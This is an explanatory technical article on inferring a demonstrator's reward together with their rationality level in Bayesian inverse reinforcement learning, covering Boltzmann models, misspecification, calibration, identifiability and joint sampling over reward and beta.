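# Inferring a demonstrator's rationality together with their reward: when it gives honest uncertainty and when it does not

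## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and where the demonstrator model enters

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of what it wants, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The person or agent who supplies the behaviour is called the demonstrator, and the data may be actions, choices between two options, or corrections. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, but economists had already been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade, as Rawat and Rust recount in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off time, distance,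 hills and scenery.

People's behaviour does not always reflect what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who takes the behaviour at face value will conclude that this person likes smoking, and can even predict correctly that they will smoke tomorrow. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) found that 67.7% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, while only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

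### States, actions and long-run reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a world that moves from state to state as someone acts in it. A state includes whatever matters for the next choice. For the smoker, that might be the hours since the last cigarette, whether there is a packet in the house, and the condition of their lungs. An action is a choice available in that state, such as lighting up or abstaining. The reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s.

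A cigarette relieves a craving now and harms health later, so the immediate reward does not settle which action serves the person better. The Q-value does. Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible from there on:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available in it, and E averages over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

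### Bayes' rule and the missing piece

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed inferring a probability distribution over reward functions in place of a single best guess. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. With R for the reward function and D for the data,

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) · P(R)

The prior P(R) is the probability of each reward function before seeing the behaviour. The likelihood P(D|R) is the probability of the observed behaviour if R were the demonstrator's reward function. Multiplying the two and rescaling so the probabilities add to one gives the reward posterior P(R|D).

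An observer can write down the prior directly, but the likelihood requires a demonstrator model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given reward function. Suppose the smoker puts a high value on health and a modest one on relief from craving. Those values alone don't determine the probability that the smoker has a cigarette on Tuesday. Until someone chooses a demonstrator model, P(D|R) is undefined. The rest of the inference method stays the same whichever model is chosen. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that each demonstrator model results in a different likelihood function. It lists several candidates, including demonstrators who are rational except for rare lapses and demonstrators with specific irrationalities.

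### The Boltzmann model

The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) ∝ exp( β · Q(s,a) )

The number β is the rationality level. At β = 0, the Q-values have no effect and every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about reward. At moderate values, the demonstrator usually takes the better action and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If lighting up and abstaining differ by one unit of Q-value, a demonstrator with β = 1 takes the better action 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 does so more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

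Ramachandran and Amir set this number in advance rather than inferring it, and described it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick actions of high value. They acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities should strictly be conditional on it as well, but treat it as a plain parameter for simplicity. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers still typically use a fixed β when they train chatbots on human preferences. The data are comparisons between two responses, and the probability of preferring the first is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. A wrong constant does damage because β determines how much each observed choice counts as evidence.

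The meaning of the randomness is less settled than the formula. Economists interpret it as reasons visible only to the demonstrator, so a smoker who abstained for one day had some good reason to. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir's version treats it as optimization errors, so the abstinent day may be a mistake.

On both readings, the Boltzmann model makes the action with the highest Q-value the most probable at any positive β. It therefore predicts that a smoker who is better off abstaining will abstain on most days. Lowering β can raise the predicted rate of smoking towards one half, but not above it. The rationality level sets the size of the errors but not their direction, and human errors often lean in a particular direction. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem, in which people judge whether a politically engaged woman is more likely to be a bank teller, or a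 bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be the more probable of the two.

A small calculation shows how much the inferred reward depends on the choice of demonstrator model. Suppose an observer considers only two reward functions. Under the first, the person is content to smoke, and smoking has a Q-value one unit higher than abstaining. Under the second, the person wants to quit, and abstaining has a Q-value one unit higher than smoking. Following the survey, the observer gives wanting to quit a prior probability of two thirds, then sees the person smoke every day for a week.

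Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a contented smoker smokes on 73% of days and a smoker who wants to quit on 27%. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds that the person is contented by about 2.7, and after seven such days the probability that they want to quit falls to 0.2%. If the model instead includes craving, so that contented smokers smoke on 95% of days and those who want to quit on 90%, the same prior and the same seven days give a 58% probability that the person wants to quit.

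### How a demonstrator model can be wrong

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, sort the possible errors by what an observer may misunderstand about a demonstrator: the actions open to them, the information they have, and the plans they are following. They treat inconsistency over time as a further case. With noise and short-sightedness added, the main ways to go wrong are these:

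- The noise level may be off, because the demonstrator is more careful or more careless than the assumed β.
- The discounting may be off: many people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and no constant discount factor produces both choices.
- The demonstrator may hold false beliefs about the world, like someone who walks to a café that has already closed and so appears to have wanted a walk.
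- The demonstrator may plan only a few steps ahead, and so miss distant rewards that they do care about.
- The demonstrator may not have had an option that the observer credits them with, in which case not taking it looks like dislike.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds to the list people who are still finding out what they like. The Boltzmann model does not represent this learning, because it assumes that people already know their reward but fail to optimize it.

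Errors of this kind often cause few bad predictions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time.

Not every error in the demonstrator model is serious. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two kinds of simulated demonstrator, neither of which matched the assumed model exactly. One had learned its behaviour by trial and error and stopped short of the optimum. The other maximized reward over slightly fewer steps than the problem called for. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method still recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. However, both demonstrators were close to optimal, unlike the daily smoker who wants to quit.

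### Calibrated, misspecified, identifiable

Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. If an inference gives each of a thousand smokers an 80% probability of wanting to quit, about 800 of them should want to. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of three ways of computing the reward posterior. They used 100 randomly generated grid worlds, small boards on which a simulated demonstrator with β = 2 moved from square to square. The 90% intervals from two of the methods contained the true reward for 89% and 90% of the squares, but those from the third contained it for only 52%. All three methods assume the Boltzmann model and the demonstrator followed it, so the third method's overconfidence came from its approximations. The other two methods' good results were obtained under favourable conditions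 and do not carry over to human demonstrators.

A model or family of models is misspecified when it does not contain the process that produced the data. A family containing only Boltzmann demonstrators is misspecified for a procrastinator. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. They first ran the inference with a model that allowed only for random error of unknown size. After six days of waiting, the model assigned high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she finished it on the final day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because only a very high noise level could account for the whole sequence. A second model, which also allowed for the kind of discounting in the $100 example, never assigned high probability to the wrong conclusion.

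More data does not always fix a misspecified model. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) gives a simple statistical example in which the only error is a wrong assumption about the spread of the data. With very large samples, the nominal 95% intervals cover the true value only about 56% of the time. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) shows that inference can also mislead when the chosen prior does not match the process that generates the unknown quantities.

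A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Under a Boltzmann model with known β, unlimited observation of the smoker would reveal how much better lighting up is than abstaining in a given state, but not the value of either. The reason is that choice probabilities depend only on differences:

log [ P(a|s) / P(a′|s) ] = β · [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) ]

Rawat and Rust illustrate how loosely this constrains the reward. In the economists' version of the model, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability reproduces any behaviour perfectly. Someone who smokes on 95% of days would get a reward of −0.05 for smoking and −3.0 for abstaining, whatever they actually wanted. Rewards that fit equally well can still predict different behaviour once the environment changes, which is when an inferred reward is supposed to be most useful.

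### Leaving the demonstrator model open

An observer who does not know which demonstrator model is right can infer the model together with the reward and average over the remaining uncertainty. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that researchers either fix the demonstrator's rationality level, β, or estimate it jointly with the reward.

In the smoking example, suppose the observer starts by giving the Boltzmann model and the craving model equal weight. Seven cigarettes in seven days are much more probable under the craving model, so it gets most of the weight in the average, and the probability that the person wants to quit is 54%. That is far more sensible than 0.2%, but it is not very far from the two thirds the observer started with, so a week of watching has taught them little about what the person wants. A wider family of models can make this worse. If the family includes every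 possible planner, meaning every map from a reward function to behaviour, behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality.

So there are two things to find out about averaging over demonstrator models: when does it help, and what does it cost?

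## What a wrong fixed rationality level does, and what fitting it repairs

With enough data, a wrong β can do very little damage. Suppose a demonstrator has β = 1 and an observer assumes β = 2. Choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by differences in Q-value, so the observer can match the behaviour exactly by inferring a reward half the true size, and halving every reward doesn't change which action is best. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved more generally that, with unlimited data from a Boltzmann demonstrator, an observer who assumes the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks all policies (complete ways of behaving) in the right order. No other error in the Boltzmann model is this harmless. A wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of where actions lead, can change even which policy the inferred reward ranks best.

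The result depends on the observer being free to rescale the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the demonstrator is ten times as rational as the observer assumes, the observer's limit on reward size must allow a reward ten times the true one. Observers often fix the scale in advance, and they rarely have unlimited data.

### Fitting β on known rewards

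Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied the harder case, with a fixed scale and only five responses to learn from, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022; conference version 2023).

The simulated demonstrators moved around a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a vector of length 1, so rescaling the reward could not compensate for a wrong β. The observer considered 1,000 such vectors. Feedback came in three forms: demonstrations of a route, comparisons between two routes, and e-stops, in which the demonstrator chooses when a robot should stop along its planned route.

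Before inferring the reward, the researchers estimated β in a calibration phase with known rewards. They gave the demonstrator four randomly chosen reward functions and collected five responses under each. Since β was the only unknown, they chose the value that made the responses most probable. The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. The demonstrator then gave five responses under a reward function unknown to the observer.

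The researchers compared an observer using the default β = 1, one using the fitted β, and an "oracle" using the true β. They scored each by regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward works as well as acting on the true one, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random. For very noisy demonstrators, fitting β reduced regret substantially, to about the oracle's level.

When the default β was too low, regret barely increased, but the inferred values became less accurate. An observer who underestimates β may therefore choose good routes while misjudging how much each colour is worth, which would matter to anyone who later weighed those values against something else.

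### Why an overestimate costs more

Three propositions in the paper are meant to explain this asymmetry. The one about mistakes is the most important. If the demonstrator picks an option worth Δ less than the best one, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β·Δ)

The bound comes from writing the Boltzmann probability as a fraction, with the chosen option's term on top and the sum over all options below, then dropping every term in the sum except the best option's. A mistake that loses one unit of reward therefore has a probability of at most 37% at β = 1, 0.7% at β = 5 and 0.005% at β = 10. A reward function under which the mistake was a good choice has no such limit, so when the assumed β is high, a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function.

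This is an upper bound, and the likelihood itself can rise before it falls. If someone picks the second best of twelve options, raising β from zero at first makes that choice more probable, because it takes probability away from the ten worse ones, and the likelihood declines exponentially only at larger β.

Another proposition holds that the posterior narrows as the assumed β rises. At β = 0 behaviour carries no information, so the posterior equals the prior. As β grows without limit, the probability of every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best falls to zero. The proof covers these two extremes but not the values in between, where confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose two candidate rewards both favour the chosen option, one by 0.1 units and the other by 3, and start with equal probability. After one observed choice, the second candidate has a probability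 of 64% at β = 1. At β = 100 the choice is almost certain under both candidates, so the odds are almost even again. Narrowing would be expected when the candidates disagree about which option is best.

The remaining proposition is that when the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood answer whatever β the observer assumes, meaning that no other reward makes the data more probable. If that were right, underestimating a perfect demonstrator would never lead an observer away from the truth. But the proof has a gap, because it drops the sum over options, which differs between reward functions.

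Three routes home are enough for a counterexample. Under a driver's true reward, route A is worth 1 and routes B and C are worth 0.9 each, so the driver always takes A. Under a rival reward, A is worth 1, B is worth 1.1 and C is worth −5. At an assumed β of 1, A has a probability of 36% under the true reward and 47% under the rival. The rival therefore fits the driver's choices better, although it implies that the driver should have taken B, and every further trip along A adds to its lead. At β = 10, the probability of A is 58% under the true reward and 27% under the rival. A weaker claim does hold, which is that a perfect demonstrator's choices never become less probable under the true reward as the assumed β rises.

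Underestimating β therefore does harm, but with few responses and a noisy demonstrator, overestimating it is usually worse. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses five times between two options that differ by one unit, and the observer has to decide between the true reward and its exact reverse. In about one run in eight, the mistakes outnumber the good choices. After three mistakes and two good choices, an observer who assumes the correct β puts 73% on the wrong reward, compared with 55% for one who assumes β = 0.2 and 99.3% for one who assumes β = 5. When all five choices are good, the observer with β = 0.2 is too cautious, putting 73% on the true reward where the correct β gives 99.3%. In this two-way choice, assuming too low a β can do no worse than ignore the data, while assuming too high a β can bring the observer arbitrarily close to certainty in the wrong reward when mistakes outnumber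 good choices.

Other simulations fit this account. For short-sighted demonstrators, Ghosal and colleagues found that raising the default β from 1 to 5 made it perform worse relative to the fitted β, while lowering it to 0.5 narrowed the gap. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, reports that assuming β = 10 for every kind of irrational demonstrator did far more damage to an observer's inferences than the irrationalities themselves did when the observer knew about them. Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low value when no good estimate of β exists. That is sensible for small, noisy data sets, though their proof does not show that it is safe in general.

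### Demonstrators who err in one direction

Fitting β would be of limited use if it worked only for demonstrators who really follow the Boltzmann model. Ghosal and colleagues therefore simulated three biases, each of which distorts how the demonstrator values the future:

- **Myopia:** the demonstrator uses too low a discount factor, and so neglects later rewards.
- **Extremal bias:** the demonstrator pays attention to the most intense moments of a route and neglects the rest.
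- **Optimism:** the demonstrator overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or underestimates it if the bias is set to pessimism.

The demonstrators chose with β = 1 according to these distorted values, so no Boltzmann model of the true values described them exactly. The oracle's model in this experiment included the bias.

Fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, but regret often remained well above the oracle's. In one test that combined both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. Results in a driving simulator were similar. Under a Boltzmann model, a short-sighted demonstrator looks noisy, so the observer infers less from each step when β is fitted. Fitting β helped substantially with myopic comparisons, within the range of bias where the oracle itself could recover the reward, but only slightly with myopic e-stops.

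Fitting β did not help when demonstrators were optimistic. To find out why, the researchers worked out which β would fit best with unlimited data under each reward function. The best-fitting β hardly changed between rewards for myopic demonstrators, but it varied more for optimistic ones, so a value fitted under the calibration rewards could be wrong for the next reward. They also found that extremely optimistic or pessimistic behaviour was far from Boltzmann behaviour under every candidate reward.

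A good fit and a stable β did not guarantee the right reward. Myopic demonstrators with a discount factor of 0.1 passed both checks, but the observer with the fitted β still did worse than the oracle. The candidate rewards all explained the behaviour about equally well, so the observer could not tell which one was true.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a compatible result by a different route. Under certain assumptions, they proved that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

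(2/c) · (distance between the demonstrator's real behaviour and the assumed model)

The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of the behaviour curves as the reward changes. If many rewards predict nearly the same behaviour, c is close to zero and the bound is useless, however well the model fits. Without the assumptions behind the bound, Hong and colleagues could construct demonstrators that were arbitrarily close to the assumed model but led to badly wrong inferred rewards.

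For myopia, Hong and colleagues' bound on the reward error grows in proportion to the error in the discount factor, which seems more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's findings. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate again concluded that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, whereas even a tiny error in the discount factor removes the guarantee. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward, while Skalse and Abate allow for all the rewards that would produce the same behaviour. In practice, Hong and colleagues' result may often be the relevant one. In their data from ten people playing a moon-landing game, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model came closer to the players' actual behaviour.

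The most important later result on fixed values of β comes from language models. Horter and colleagues trained reward models on preference data in which three out of four labels favoured an answer containing a cognitive bias. They tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1.0, as well as random values. On the larger of their two test sets, every model trained this way chose the correct answer only about 2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same language model before this training. A low β didn't help because a constant weakens every label equally, so the biased labels still outweigh the others.

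They then gave each comparison its own β, lower when a language model acting as judge rated the preferred answer as reflecting a bias. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points relative to fixed β. For the four it detected at close to chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The varying β added information from outside the preference data, which a constant β fitted to the same labels could not have done.

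### The test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five reward functions, shown on screen as points per colour. The researchers made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit. To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β on a participant's responses under the other four.

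Fitting the rationality level β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

These results come from 35 trials, but each person contributed five, so the study provides little evidence about how much β varies across a population. The participants also pursued assigned points, with the same controls during calibration and testing, so a β measured this way may not hold when people act on their own values in ordinary life. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into a person's head, which may be difficult outside games and simulators.

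### Choosing what to ask

β also affects which question is worth asking. In the active version of the method, a robot picks the query with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer should change its distribution over rewards the most. To calculate this gain, the robot has to predict the possible answers, which it does using β.

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which a person picks one route out of all possible routes, are the most informative kind of feedback only when the person is fairly rational. When they gave all three kinds of feedback the same low β, comparisons were more informative. A careless person with many options will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison leaves only two options, and the robot can select a pair whose ranking depends on which candidate reward is correct. However, the robot may ask about a difference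 the person doesn't care about, and this becomes more likely the more things they might care about.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, even when the demonstrator is perfect. The proof relies on comparisons being able to rank any two routes, including routes with different starting points, which demonstrations never compare. This result is compatible with the advantage Ghosal and colleagues found for demonstrations at high β, because they measured something different, namely what a robot learns from a single query.

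A wrong β can therefore do harm both when the robot chooses a question and when it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects by correcting β for one step at a time. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops, and the robot assumed 1 for all of them. Using the correct β to choose the question helped a great deal. Once the robot asked for comparisons, it merely underestimated how reliable they were. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in the same order, and the robot assumed 10 for all of them. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, which were the best choice, but trusted them far too much, so correcting β for interpreting the answer helped more than correcting it for choosing the question.

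The choice of question was less sensitive to errors in β in a later paper, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Adding random overestimates of up to 3 to each person's β while selecting questions and people left the results stable. However, the overestimates affected only the selection step, and errors of that size could not reverse the order of β values as far apart as 0.1 and 10.

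It is sometimes better to ask a less rational person. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, simulated 21 people with β between 0 and 4 who compared restaurants. A perfectly rational person who slightly prefers one restaurant picks it every time, which reveals the order but not how close the two are. Someone less rational sometimes picks the other, and how often they do so shows the size of the gap. Choosing whom to ask on this basis worked better than always asking the most rational person. The method typically started with high-β people to learn which option was better, then moved to lower-β people to learn by how much.

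Barnett and colleagues assumed that every β was known. If a person's β is unknown, frequent mistakes could mean either that two restaurants are nearly as good as each other or that the person is careless.

### One fitted number

Calibration resolves that ambiguity by fixing the reward while β is measured. But Ghosal and colleagues then use the single best-fitting β in the inference as if it were exact, so the reward posterior does not reflect the uncertainty about β that remains after twenty responses. Because they do not marginalize over β, their results cannot show whether doing so would give better-calibrated uncertainty.

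When no known-reward task is available, the paper suggests fitting β to ordinary data by averaging over the possible rewards. That would still produce a single value of β, whereas full joint inference would keep a distribution over β and average over it when estimating the reward.

Ordinary data can reveal β only if the scale of the reward is fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. That is correct when the observer can rescale the reward freely, but the grid experiments fixed its scale and so avoided this particular obstacle.

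## The joint posterior over reward and rationality level

Joint inference applies Bayes' rule to the reward and β at once:

P(R,β|D) ∝ P(D|R,β) · P(R) · P(β)

The likelihood multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of all the observed actions:

P(D|R,β) = ∏ [ exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β·Q(s,a′)) ]

Multiplying P(R) by P(β) assumes that, before any data arrive, knowing the reward would tell the observer nothing about β. To get a distribution over rewards alone, the observer marginalizes over β:

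P(R|D) = Σ over β of P(R|D,β) · P(β|D)

If β is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. Each P(R|D,β) is the posterior over rewards that the observer would have reached by fixing β at that value. The weights P(β|D) depend on the data, so a value of β that fits the behaviour poorly gets little weight.

### Three choices out of four

Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, equally probable at the start. Under R1, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. Under R2, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The demonstrator picks A in three of four choices.

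Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of R1 by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. Three As and one B leave a net factor of exp(2β), so P(R1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)) for any fixed β. An observer who gives the values 0.2, 1 and 5 equal prior probability gets these results:

| β | P(R1) if β is fixed at this value | Probability of this β after the four choices |
|---|---|---|
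| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | 0.03 |
| Averaged over all three | 0.74 | |

A plain average of the three fixed-β answers would be 0.83. The marginal is lower because the most confident answer comes from the β that fits worst. At β = 5 a demonstrator makes the worse choice only 0.7% of the time, and under either reward at least one of these four choices was a mistake. The observed sequence therefore has probability 0.3% at β = 5, compared with about 6% at each of the other two values.

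If the demonstrator had picked A all four times, β = 5 would have had 70% of the weight and P(R1) would have been 0.97. With 30 As in 40 choices, the same proportion as before, β = 1 has 97% of the weight and P(R1) exceeds 0.999. So in this example the observer can learn β and the reward from the same choices. The 0.74 depends on the prior, and would be the right confidence for a population in which the three values of β were equally common.

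### Drawing samples from the joint posterior

Six combinations of reward and β are easy to list. A maze with a separate reward in every square is not, so observers usually approximate the joint posterior with random samples. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, described an early sampler for this purpose. It builds a long list of (R, β) pairs in which each pair should appear in proportion to its posterior probability:

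1. Draw a candidate reward function from the prior P(R).
2. Draw a candidate β from a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and so excludes demonstrators who favour worse actions.
3. Solve for the optimal Q-values under the candidate reward, and convert them to action probabilities using the candidate β.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the observed actions to get the candidate's likelihood.
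5. Either accept the candidate and add it to the list, or reject it and add the current pair again.

Marginalizing is then trivial. The observer ignores the β in each pair and counts how often each reward appears.

The acceptance rule in the last step determines whether the list has the right proportions. The general rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, accepts a candidate x′ in place of the current pair x with probability

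min{ 1, [f(x′)/g(x′)] / [f(x)/g(x)] }

where f is the distribution the observer wants and g is the one that generates the candidates. Here f is proportional to the likelihood L times the prior p, and g is the prior itself. The prior therefore cancels, which leaves

min{ 1, L(x′)/L(x) }

A candidate pair that explains the behaviour better than the current one is always accepted, and one that explains it half as well is accepted half the time.

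The formulas in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's text lead to this rule, but line 5 of their printed Algorithm 1 does not match it. That line divides the likelihood L by the prior density p of the candidate reward and β, although the candidates are already drawn from the prior. A sampler that followed the printed line would draw from p · (L/p) = L, so the prior would drop out. The line should compute the likelihood alone. The follow-up paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), is consistent with this correction, since its simplest algorithm draws pairs from the prior and weights each by its likelihood, without dividing by the prior density.

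The error matters even in the two-reward example. Suppose β has a Gamma(1,1) prior, with density exp(−β), instead of three equally likely values. After three As and one B, the correct rule gives P(R1) = 0.76, while the printed rule gives 0.875. If the demonstrator had picked A every time, the printed rule would not converge to any distribution, because the likelihood under R1 approaches 1 as β grows and nothing would limit β.

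Their tests used this Gamma(1,1) prior for β and a uniform prior for the rewards. Dividing by a uniform density changes nothing, so if the code followed the printed line, the error would have affected only β. The damage would also have been limited in practice, because 10,000 draws from Gamma(1,1) seldom include a value much above 10.

### What the first tests measured

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the sampler on randomly generated decision problems with four actions, and on random mazes in which a move succeeded 70% of the time. The simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model. For each setting, the researchers averaged over 100 runs, drawing 10,000 samples and using the first 2,000 steps as a warm-up.

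They measured policy loss, which is the shortfall in value, summed over all states, from acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. The sampler's policies had lower loss than the demonstrator's own behaviour, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. An observer can outperform a demonstrator by inferring the demonstrator's goal and pursuing it without the noise. The sampler also did better than three earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, and its losses fell as the demonstrations got longer.

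These results do not show that the joint posterior was calibrated, because an observer who is far too confident will still have a low policy loss if the inferred reward ranks the actions correctly. They also do not isolate the benefit of averaging over β, which would have required running the same sampler with β fixed. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis themselves attributed the weaker results of Ramachandran and Amir's method to its restrictive prior. Bajgar and colleagues checked calibration in grid-world tests, but they took β as given.

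Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also objected that the earlier method's likelihood, as they read it, was exp(β·ΣQ), with no sum over alternative actions in the denominator. Joint inference could not work with this formula. In the example, three As would contribute exp(3β) under R1, which grows without limit as β rises, so the observer would conclude that the demonstrator was perfectly rational despite the mistake. Including the denominator makes a bad choice improbable at high β, so a mistake counts as evidence against a high β.

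### The cost of each sample

Solving for the Q-values is the expensive step, because it means planning the best course of action from every state, and a sampler may have to do it thousands of times. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues reverse the order. Their sampler proposes Q-values and works out the reward that would produce them:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

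This takes one step of arithmetic and no planning. The prior applies to rewards, so the sampler also needs a correction factor for the change of variables, though leaving this factor out made little difference in practice. The method keeps β fixed.

Treating β as unknown would add little computation in either approach. Optimal Q-values do not depend on β, so once an observer has them for a candidate reward, trying a hundred values of β only requires recalculating the action probabilities. Joint inference is limited more by how well the data can distinguish between combinations of reward and β than by computing time.

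Robots that have to react quickly still use approximations. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a joint distribution over β and the reward parameters as the ideal for a robot that plans around a moving person. Where that is impractical, it suggests keeping a single running estimate of the reward and updating β as if the estimate were true. In the example, an observer who treated R1 as certain would put 56% on β = 1 and 40% on β = 0.2, compared with 48% and 50% under the joint posterior. This approximation tends to overestimate how rational people are, because their choices are evaluated under whichever reward makes those choices look best.

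*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses the full joint distribution for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it, and marginalizes over β when planning. If no reward the robot can represent explains a push, low values of β become more probable, and the robot may continue with its original plan. A low β may therefore mean that the person was correcting something the robot cannot represent, rather than that they were careless.

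### Why data cannot separate scale from β

The example worked because R1 and R2 fixed the size of the rewards. If the size is unknown too, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of every possible observation unchanged.

For optimal Q-values the proof is short. Multiply every reward by a positive number c. If Q satisfied the equation Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[max Q(s′,a′)] before, then c·Q satisfies it now, because the maximum of a set of numbers scales along with them. Replacing β with β/c gives

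(β/c) · c·Q(s,a) = β · Q(s,a)

The Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the product of the rationality level and the reward, so the same choices can have two explanations. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe these as a highly rational agent in a low-stakes game and a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game.

Some demonstrator models use soft Q-values, which include a bonus for keeping one's behaviour random. In these models, the value of a state is

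V(s) = w · log Σ over a of exp( Q(s,a)/w )

where w, the entropy weight, says how much randomness is worth in units of reward. When w = 1/β, the result is again exact, since replacing β with β/c multiplies w by c and therefore V by c as well. It fails if w stays at 1 while β varies. Two options worth 0 each would then have a soft value of log 2, or 0.69, however large the rewards elsewhere were. In principle, an observer could use this mismatch to tell scale from β, but the answer would come from the choice of w and not from anything about the demonstrator.

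The reward can be split into a direction, meaning the relative values of things, and a size m. The data provide information only about the direction and the product β·m. Once the observer knows those, how the posterior divides the product between β and m depends only on the prior. Suppose log β and log m have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unlimited data reveal that the product is 10. The best guess for both β and m is then about 3.2, the square root of 10, and the standard deviation of log β has fallen only from 1 to 0.71.

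### Fixing β at 1 does not avoid the problem

An observer who sets β = 1 and lets the rewards take any size is still inferring β, as part of the size of the reward differences. A demonstrator with β = 1 whose options differ in reward by 5 makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as one with β = 5 whose options differ by 1.

The prior on reward size therefore also acts as a prior on rationality. In the example with three As and one B, suppose β is fixed at 1 and the difference in reward between A and B is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the size of the difference has the same exponential prior that β had earlier, the probability that A is better is again 0.76. It stays close to 0.5 with a very narrow prior on the size and approaches 0.875 with a very wide one. An observer who chooses a wide prior to assume as little as possible about the reward is therefore assuming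 that the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes.

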